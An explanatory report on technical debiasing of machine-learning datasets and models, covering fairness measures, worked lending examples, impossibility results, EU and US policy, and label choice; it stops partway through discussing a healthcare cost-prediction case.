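# Technical debiasing of datasets and AI models: cleaning data, generating synthetic data, learning categories, and what these methods cannot decide

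## What debiasing means and where it can be done

Technical debiasing means changing a dataset, a model or a model's outputs so that a computer system stops treating some groups of people worse than others. Most of these systems use machine learning. An algorithm extracts a pattern, called a model, from many past cases, and an organisation applies it to new ones. Banks use such models to price loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The past cases contain inequalities and mistakes, which a model fitted to them tends to reproduce.

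Research on debiasing is fairly young. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on debiasing models that use tables of data to sort people into two or more classes. Fewer than ten a year appeared between 2009 and 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Most of this work starts from a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

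### Three meanings of bias

People who work on these systems use the word "bias" for at least three things: a systematic error, a difference between groups, and an unfair difference. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) illustrates the distinction with Amazon's free same-day delivery. If Amazon's estimates of delivery times were always a few hours too early, they would be biased in the statistical sense, and one could find the error without knowing anything about social groups. A 2016 investigation found a difference between groups. In many US cities, the share of White residents whose neighbourhood qualified for the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor, but the difference exists whether or not one accepts that reply.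 A system that favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit would also create a difference between two groups of households, and hardly anyone would object to it. Calling the racial difference unfair therefore takes a further argument, which in this case draws on the history of segregation in American cities.

In lending, the three meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 using a model that excludes race and gender. On average the platform rated women as safer borrowers than men, and it did lose a smaller share of its money on them. That is a group difference, and US law accepts creditworthiness as a reason for charging different prices. But the model slightly overestimated women's risk of default, so they paid more than their risk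 warranted, and loans to women returned 9.1% a year against 8.3% for loans to men. Women were therefore harmed by an error, and arguably by an unfair price, even though a comparison of average risk ratings would have shown them as the favoured group.

The pattern is reversed for Black borrowers. Their default risk was higher on average, but the model understated it, so their loans were cheap relative to the risk and returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other ethnic groups. The profit figures cannot establish whether that is unfair, or to whom. They also call for some caution, because the lender withheld its own risk score and Coots and colleagues had to rebuild one from the same input data. For race and gender, they had only the platform's estimates, derived from applicants' names. Still, among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White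 borrowers and women less often than men, as one would expect if the lender's own score had the same errors.

### From people to decisions

To build a lending model, a bank collects records about people, gives each record a label (the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict) and trains the model. It then uses the model to make decisions. Bias can enter at every step. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies six sources of it.

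Some bias exists before anyone collects data. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match that share, but it might still be undesirable. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and perfect measurement does not remove it.

The records also cover some people better than others. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it recognised some categories, such as "bridegroom", less well in pictures from Pakistan or India. A model can serve a small group badly even when the sample is proportional, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

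Labels are even harder to deal with. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders constructed the notion of "creditworthiness" for their own purposes, and that it is not a property people simply have or lack. Any label used for it, such as a repayment history or a loan officer's opinion, is a substitute.

In training, engineers may fit a single model to groups in which the same facts mean different things, or compare candidate models on test data that under-represents some of the people the finished system will affect. The model's prediction must then be turned into a decision. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses separate notation for the two, with a decision rule, in the simplest case a cut-off, turning the prediction into a yes or a no. A sound prediction can still lead to a bad decision, for instance when a judge reads a risk score in a way its designers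 never intended. Decisions also shape the next round of data. Applicants who are refused a bank loan have no chance to repay it, so later repayment data under-represents them, as de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness in machine learning*.

Whether a fix works depends on which of these steps caused the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women and the problem shrinks, because the model had too few examples of them. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on scores from human assessors, and it rates women lower. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because the assessors' scores were themselves biased and the new records come with the same kind of scores.

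### Before, during or after training

Technical debiasing methods can change the data before training (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing), or the outputs of a finished model (post-processing). None of them changes the people or circumstances from which the data come. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing. The counts overlap because 70 publications combine methods.

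The choice of where to debias depends partly on access. A cleaned dataset can go into almost any model, which suits an organisation that controls the data but not the software. *Classification*, a chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, notes that acting during training can preserve the most usefulness, because the algorithm optimises for accuracy and the fairness rule together. But this requires the raw data and the whole training set-up, and the technique usually fits only certain types of model. Post-processing needs neither the data nor the training set-up, so it works even on a vendor's model whose inner workings the buyer has never seen. However, it often sets a different cut-off for each group, which many people object to.

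Someone who can change the data can clean existing records or generate synthetic ones. Cleaning means correcting or dropping doubtful records, changing labels, or counting some records more than others (reweighting). Synthetic data are records, images or texts that a model or a rule produces, rather than observations of the world, and they can be added to the real data or used in their place. A different approach is to have an algorithm learn categories from patterns in the data, without any human group labels. The algorithm typically represents each person, text or image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar items close together, and then groups neighbours into a category. Learned categories can help to find badly served people whose group nobody recorded, and they can also partly replace human labels.

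### A small loan table

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants from two groups, A and B. A loan officer judged each applicant creditworthy or not, and the bank wants to train a model on those judgements.

| Group | Applicants | Recorded as creditworthy | Recorded as not creditworthy | Share creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| B | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Both | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

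The shares in the last column are the base rates. The records do not show whether the officers were right.

Three measures of fairness recur in nearly all the work on debiasing. In their formulas, G is the group, Y is the label (1 for creditworthy), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval) and R is the model's score between 0 and 1. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

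P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The label does not appear in the formula for the parity gap. If the bank approves exactly the people whom the officers recorded as creditworthy, it approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and the gap is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Dividing the rates instead gives a ratio of 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57. Some authors connect a minimum ratio of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" that comes up in American debates about practices that look neutral but have unequal effects.

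Equal opportunity looks only at the people who merit approval, and requires that they receive it at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

A bank that copies the officers' judgements passes this test. It approves 42 of 42 creditworthy applicants in group A and 16 of 16 in group B, so the gap is zero, although the parity gap is still 30 points. Real models make mistakes, and one that approved 36 of the 42 and 12 of the 16 would have rates of 86% and 75%, a gap of about 11 points. The measure relies on the label to define who is creditworthy, so it can be no more reliable than the label.

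Calibration concerns the score. A given score should mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r, for every score r that the model gives out in both groups

If scores are calibrated within each group, about 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 should be creditworthy in both A and B. If the bank gave all 100 applicants a score of 0.58, the score would be right for the table as a whole but too low for A and too high for B. If it gave everyone in A a score of 0.70 and everyone in B a score of 0.40, each score would match that group's record. But these scores would ignore everything about an applicant except the group, so calibration alone is a fairly weak guarantee. When base rates differ, as they do in this table, the three measures generally conflict.

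### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means removing the protected attribute so that the model cannot use it directly. But the model can still use proxies, which are features that carry information about the attribute without naming it.

Adding a district to each record in the loan table shows how this works. Say 50 of the 60 applicants in group A live in the north of the city and 10 in the south, while 5 of the 40 in group B live in the north and 35 in the south. Suppose also that 70% of group A and 40% of group B are creditworthy in both districts, so the district makes no difference within either group. The bank deletes the group column and trains a model on the district alone. In the north, 37 of 55 applicants are creditworthy (67%), and in the south 21 of 45 (47%). A model trained to minimize errors approves applicants from any district where more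 than half are creditworthy, so it approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south.

The model approves 50 of 60 applicants in group A (83%) and 5 of 40 in group B (12.5%). The parity gap is now about 71 points, more than twice the gap in the officers' records. Fourteen of the 16 creditworthy applicants in group B are refused. With the group column as its only input, the same kind of model would have approved all of A and none of B, so deleting that column had a small effect. The district was related to creditworthiness only through the group.

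Location is also the standard example of a proxy in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey that judges unawareness "generally insufficient". Many weak features can also act as a proxy together. *Classification* notes that American women were only slightly more likely than men to visit Pinterest, but a whole browsing history of such weak signals is enough to predict gender fairly well. A model trained without the attribute can then make essentially the same decisions as one trained with it.

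Training a model to guess the protected attribute from the rest of the data measures how much the other variables reveal about it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on several standard datasets. The guesses were scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult (a dataset for predicting income), 0.998 for gender in a collection of chest X-rays, and only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables (a dataset about employment).

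Strong proxies also worsen the effects of other faults in the data. Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, trained models on the damaged data and tested them on undamaged data. The equal-opportunity gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on Adult but stayed at 0.05 on Folktables, which has weaker proxies. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone would not prove much. But when they removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute one at a time, the damage from flipped labels shrank in both datasets.

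Deleting the proxies as well sometimes helps, but the scores of a model that cannot tell the groups apart will generally not be calibrated for each group. The lending audit found a similar problem. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their rebuilt risk model, its estimates came into line with actual defaults in every group, while its overall accuracy barely changed (AUC 0.667 against 0.665). Approval rates would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black borrowers. US lending law forbids lenders to use such a model.

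Deletion also makes fairness harder to measure in practice. All three fairness formulas contain G, so a bank that never records the group cannot compute any of them directly. It has to guess the group from names, as the lending platform did for the audit.

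## Deciding what an unbiased result would be

Even a bank that records every applicant's group has to decide what the result should look like before it can debias anything. Every debiasing method shrinks some quantity, and a person has to pick which one. If the bank in the loan table copies its officers' decisions and wants only equal opportunity, measured against its own records, it has nothing to correct. If it wants demographic parity at group A's approval rate of 70%, it has to approve 28 of the 40 people in group B, 12 more than the officers would have.

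De Bodt and colleagues list 19 measures of fairness and find no general rule for matching types of bias to measures, because biases in data, algorithms and users' behaviour feed into one another. Two mathematical results, published in 2016 and 2017, show that the bank can almost never satisfy every measure at once when two groups have different base rates.

### Why the measures conflict

Both results respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not gone on to reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same probability of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were true of the same data. *Fair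 prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with the property Northpointe defended must have unequal error rates of some kind.

The argument depends on three rates, defined here for lending. Precision is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. Recall is the share of creditworthy applicants who get approved, which is also the rate used to assess equal opportunity. The false positive rate is the share of uncreditworthy applicants who get approved.

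Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. It contains pn creditworthy people, and the model approves recall × pn of them. For every correct approval there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, so the number of wrong approvals is recall × pn × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who are not creditworthy gives Chouldechova's identity:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

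If two groups have the same precision and recall but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. This follows arithmetically from how the measures are defined, so it holds for any model or human decision-maker.

To apply it to the loan table, we can take the officers' records as true and multiply every count by ten to avoid fractions. Group A then has 600 applicants, 420 of them creditworthy, and group B has 400, of whom 160 are creditworthy. If a model has precision and recall of 0.8 in both groups, it approves 336 of the 420 creditworthy applicants in group A and 84 (47%) of the 180 others. In group B it approves 128 of the 160 creditworthy applicants and 32 (13%) of the 240 others. An uncreditworthy applicant is therefore three and a half times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B, even though precision and recall, both sensible measures, are the same in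 the two groups.

The bank can move the inequality around:

| What the bank equalises | Precision (A / B) | Recall (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 47% / 13% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 23% / 80% | 13% / 13% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 86% / 64% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% |

Equalising precision and the false positive rate in this way means turning away 324 of the 420 creditworthy applicants in group A. The bank cannot raise group B's false positive rate to 47% instead, because with precision held at 0.8, that rate reaches only 17% even when the bank approves every creditworthy person in group B. If the bank equalises recall and the false positive rate, 36% of approved applicants in group B are bad risks, against 14% in group A, which gives anyone who handles the approved loans a reason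 to trust group B's loans less.

Among the 6,150 defendants in the Broward County data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean rating about 70% of Black reoffenders low-risk. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. A false positive in court can mean a harsher penalty, whereas in lending it means receiving a loan, though one that may end in default. The same imbalance in false positive rates therefore burdens the group with the higher base rate in court and favours it in lending.

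Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, creditworthy people have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not creditworthy also have the same average score in both groups. Suppose a share p of a group is creditworthy, with an average score of x, and the rest have an average score of y. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of creditworthy people in it, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). For group A in the loan table that gives y = 2.33 × (1 − x), and for group B y = 0.67 × (1 − x). The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the model never makes a mistake.

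There are therefore two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, a model can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that score would not help a lender choose between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same exceptions apply to Chouldechova's result. For example, if the model never approves anyone wrongly, the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

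A model that copies the loan officers' decisions achieves perfect prediction, as far as anyone can tell from the records, but still leaves the 30-point gap in approvals. Whether that gap needs correcting depends on what produced it.

### Three explanations of a 30-point gap

The records may be wrong. If the officers misjudged 12 creditworthy applicants in group B, then 28 of the 40 are actually creditworthy, or 70%, the same as in group A. A model that copies the officers approves only 16 of those 28, so its true equal-opportunity rate in group B is 57%, although it scores 100% against the records. The right correction in this case is to repair the labels or train the model on a more trustworthy outcome. Demographic parity can serve as a stopgap, since unequal approval rates are a sign of error if the groups are alike.

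Or the records may be right, and the gap may be the result of past injustice. Lower wages, worse schools or a lack of family wealth may have left people in group B less able to repay. Approving 28 applicants from group B would still mean approving 12 more than the officers did, but under this explanation those 12 would have a high chance of default. Relabelling them as creditworthy would add false labels to the data. This explanation is instead a reason for an openly chosen policy, such as a lower cut-off for group B with the bank or the state absorbing the losses, loan guarantees, or help outside the lending system. People who agree about the injustice can still disagree about whether a bank should pay for it.

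The gap may also be real and acceptable. Perhaps applicants in group B asked for larger loans relative to their incomes. The bank would then leave the gap alone and look for errors in the model, checking that its scores are calibrated and that it applies one standard to everyone. American law on unequal effects makes a similar distinction. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. An early version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

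The table has the same numbers (42, 18, 16 and 24) under all three explanations, and a thousand more rows of officers' judgements would not help tell them apart. Repayment histories could expose wrong records, at least for people who were given loans. But they can't establish whether a gap is unjust or acceptable, because that depends on how the difference arose and who should be responsible for it. More than one explanation can also be partly right. For example, the officers might have misjudged five of the 12 and been right about the other seven.

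*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same difficulty with arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same crime, a model trained on arrests will rate that group as riskier. The true rate of reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so the paper treats an assumption about the groups as unavoidable. Chouldechova gives a similar warning about the COMPAS data. US police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest official figures at the time, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the base rates of 51% and 39% are also in doubt.

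Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named these assumptions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision should ideally be based on, such as a person's real ability to repay, from the features one can observe. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations closely reflect the qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities, and any large difference in the records comes from how people were observed. They also give a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision should ignore the difference because it comes from circumstances outside people's control. The assumption therefore covers both wrong records and past injustice. The two readings are mathematically identical, but they mean very different things for the 12 extra borrowers in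 group B.

Friedler and colleagues then showed which methods each view can justify. If the observations are reliable, treating people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar abilities similarly. If the groups are equal, a method that equalises outcomes between them avoids discrimination. Either method can do harm if its assumption is wrong. Equalising outcomes between groups that differ in ability gives some people worse decisions than less able members of the other group, and trusting biased records passes the bias on.

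The college admissions example from Friedler and colleagues shows that the choice can depend on an institution's goals rather than its beliefs about facts. An admissions office that wants to reward achievement at the time of application may take grades and test scores at face value. Another that sees college as a social equaliser may deliberately treat applicants from different class backgrounds as equal. Friedler and colleagues borrow this framing from the economist John Roemer, who asks when in a person's life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own efforts.

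### Preserving or transforming the status quo

Most published fairness measures use the recorded labels as the standard. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its labels without error would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, calibration, equal precision and equal false positive rates are all bias preserving. Any other measure is "bias transforming". The simplest is demographic parity, which a model can fail even if it copies its labels perfectly.

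The paper classifies 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review as bias preserving under this test. Two of the 13 qualify only where a model can predict perfectly without using the protected attribute. The impossibility results therefore concern a narrower choice than they first seem to, because they force a bank to choose among measures that all take the label as correct. Before making that choice, the bank has to decide whether to accept the label at all.

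Preserving the status quo can disadvantage individuals, as it did in England in 2020. When school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, assigned grades with an algorithm that adjusted them to fit each school's past results. This capped the marks of strong students at schools with weak records. The adjustment hurt poorer students and those from ethnic minorities most, and after a public outcry the authorities used teachers' predictions instead. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm had worked as designed, since its purpose was to reproduce historical patterns. Replacing it did not address the reasons some schools had weaker results.

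They base their recommendation on a reading of EU non-discrimination law. They argue that the law aims at substantive equality, which requires both applying the same rules to everyone and changing the conditions that hold some groups back. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions about people may reproduce a disparity that it then has to justify in court. So they prefer bias-transforming measures, which require someone to state openly which inequalities the system should keep. One option is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who share a stated attribute, such as a salary above a certain level. Choosing that attribute is a political decision, and a developer could pick one that hides the disparity, but people outside the company can at least inspect and dispute the choice.

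Demographic parity is also easier to check, because a bank can do so from its decisions alone. To check equal opportunity after launch, the bank would also need repayment data on refused applicants, and banks seldom lend to people who fail their risk assessment just to collect that data.

Bias-preserving measures are not always as bad as the name suggests. If the label accurately records who has diabetes, preserving it is the goal. The authors accept that bias-transforming measures can go wrong too, and give an example from lending. If lower wages have left one group less able to repay, blindly enforcing demographic parity could give people in that group loans they cannot afford and lead to more bankruptcies among them.

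### When parity hurts the people it should help

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that formal fairness rules can harm the groups they are meant to protect, and that designers should look at the consequences of each decision instead.

Their first example is diabetes screening, where a patient should have a blood test if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, the cut-off is a 2% risk of diabetes. Medical researchers have suggested a cut-off of 1.5% for everyone. In survey data on about 15,000 US adults, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans have a risk above 1.5%, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some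 Asian patients would then miss a test they should have, and some White patients would have one they don't need, so members of both groups would be worse off and nobody would be better off.

The problem arises because a screening rate depends on the whole spread of risk in a group, whereas a fair standard, on this view, concerns the people near the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that for almost every set of differing risk distributions, no policy that is best for patients satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. Lending can work similarly. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that borrowers benefit from a loan but also bear much of the cost of a default, through fees and damaged credit. If the bank estimates risk accurately, a lower approval threshold for group B may harm some of its members.

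The screening example is unusually simple, however, because a blood test settles who has the disease, everybody agrees on the purpose, and testing one patient does not prevent testing another. The loan table has none of these advantages. Its labels are the officers' opinions, and if the officers underrated group B, a single cut-off based on those opinions holds group B to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this problem and argue that parity does not solve it either. A parity rule can require the bank to approve 12 more people in group B, but it cannot identify which 12 the officers misjudged. That seems right, though it leaves a bank that cannot obtain better labels with two crude options, a single cut-off based on the officers' opinions or a parity rule.

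Another reply is that people value several things at once in many decisions, and equal access may be one of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a million applicants to a college with room for a quarter of them. They tested five fairness definitions that depend on cause and effect, for example on whether an applicant would have graduated if admitted. Each definition led the college to admit a class that was both less diverse and less academically prepared than one it could have admitted without the rule. Two of the definitions could be met only by a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

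That is a serious problem for those definitions, but the paper's general proof does not extend to demographic parity or to equal false positive rates. A college or bank that values equal access for its own sake can choose parity without necessarily doing worse on all its goals. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They object to using a formula in place of the goal. If a bank wants more lending in group B, they would have it say how much more and at what cost.

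People can also satisfy a fairness formula in useless ways. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are especially prone to a problem familiar in management, that a measure stops being a good one once people have to meet it as a target. For example, a bank ordered to approve 70% of the 40 applicants in group B could pick 28 of them at random.

For the loan table, the objection is strongest if group B's applicants really are less likely to repay, and much weaker if the officers were wrong about them. The objection therefore cannot replace an investigation of the labels.

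### Rival official definitions

Governments disagree about the target too. In 2019 a bill in Idaho would have required risk assessment tools for defendants awaiting trial to have equal error rates across groups. The bill failed. Where base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool that met this requirement could not also have had equal precision across them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable size for a gap. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026,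 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that EU non-discrimination law also has no fixed test, deliberately, and that judges weigh each case in its context. This lets the law adapt, but it gives engineers little guidance on what result to aim for. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

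In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the principles into federal contracts.

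Each government has a reason the other would find hard to dismiss. The EU's lawmakers were concerned that credit scoring affects access to housing and basic services, and that a system trained on past decisions can carry old discrimination into new ones. In its order, the US government objects to developers distorting the truth for the sake of representation, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. People who asked for a historical picture got a false one without being told about the adjustment. But it takes judgement to decide which judgements count as ideological under the US order, or which disparities count as bias under the European rules.

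A company could comply with both, because the EU duty covers data for high-risk systems and the US order covers language models that federal agencies buy. The two differ in what they require when accurate records reflect inequality. In 2018, 5% of chief executives were women. An image generator that showed a higher share without disclosing it would be open to challenge under the American principles. In Europe, a provider that trained a hiring system on data with the same 5% would have to ask whether the data could lead to discrimination.

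Another US order matters more for a bank with a 30-point gap. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that look neutral but have unequal effects. According to the order, such rules push organisations to balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits, which undermines equal treatment of individuals. EU law still requires an organisation to justify a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If A and B were ethnic groups, a bank in the EU might have to defend the gap in court, while an American bank would have less reason to expect questions from a federal agency.

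## Choosing the groups and checking the outcome label

If A and B in the loan table are ethnic groups, someone decided who belongs to each. Someone also chose a loan officer's opinion as the measure of creditworthiness. Debiasing methods don't check either decision, so a bank can close the gap between A and B while leaving a larger one between subgroups of B, or equalize the two groups' results on a poor measure of creditworthiness.

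### What broad categories hide

Suppose group B's 40 applicants come from two communities of 20 each, and the officers recorded 12 people in the first community as creditworthy and 4 in the second. The 40% base rate in the table is then an average of 60% in the first community and 20% in the second. If the bank approves 28 people in group B to match group A's rate of 70%, it might approve everyone in the first community and 8 people in the second. The parity gap between A and B would be zero, but the second community's approval rate would be only 40%.

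In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in medicine. American hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients. The researchers used data from 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves broadly or more specifically, giving four broad groups and 26 narrower ones. They used four measures of performance to test how well risk scores predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or a transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

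For the models they trained themselves, the researchers compared the spread in performance across the four broad groups with the average spread within each group. The spread within groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. For example, Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's scheme counts as White, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of those who were admitted.

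Small groups give noisy estimates, which alone could have produced some of this spread. But when Movva and colleagues shrank the broad groups to a similar size, the differences between the broad groups were still smaller than the differences within them. The models also didn't do consistently worse on smaller groups when predicting admissions or critical outcomes, so collecting more records might not have helped much. The narrower groups differed in their symptoms, in how often each outcome occurred, and in what a given symptom implied about the outcome. However, the data come from one hospital, and only about 20% of patients gave a narrower group, so the study had to treat the rest of each broad group as a separate group.

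Finer groups also make each figure less certain. The Boston data include 250 Cuban patients with 779 visits. If 3% of those visits led to a return within 72 hours, as in the data overall, any estimate of how many returns the model misses would be based on about 23 cases. In the imaginary second community above, with four creditworthy people, a single wrong refusal lowers the equal-opportunity rate by 25 percentage points.

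### Combinations of traits

Harm can also fall on people who share two traits, and checking each trait separately may not reveal it. Suppose that half of each group in the loan table are women, and that the bank approves 70 of the 100 applicants as follows:

| Group | Men approved | Women approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 of 30 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
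| Both | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The bank has demographic parity between A and B and between men and women, but women in group B get loans at little more than half the rate of men in that group. Researchers call combinations such as "women in group B" intersectional groups. Checking all of them soon becomes impractical. Splitting the 26 groups in the Boston study by sex and five age bands would make 260 cells, many of them nearly empty.

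Somebody therefore has to choose which groups to check, and researchers tend to choose the same few. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic variables, most often sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Socioeconomic variables such as insurance or income appeared in 19%, clinical variables such as other illnesses in 14%, and features of the institution, such as the make of scanner, in 5%. The sample is narrow because the review searched a single database and required the phrase "bias mitigation".

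The same researchers interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. The interviews identified 11 groups that might be at risk, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. These are informed suspicions, and someone would still have to measure whether the tools serve those groups worse. But interviews are an easy way to find candidates that a list of protected attributes leaves out. In automated essay marking, for example, whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more than ethnicity. A mitigation method applied to the wrong groups can fail the people who most need it, so some methods search for badly served groups without any labels.

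Even race, a familiar category, has no standard classification. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a survey that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the US Census. They also cite evidence that small changes in how researchers define groups can double the measured disparity.

### A label that measured cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen label is also medical. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the program's scores, its input data and the patients' later health records for 6,079 Black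 and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

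The program did not use race as an input. It learned to predict each patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, and it did this well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 that year and White patients cost $4,995. The program was nearly unbiased when tested for calibration with cost as the outcome.

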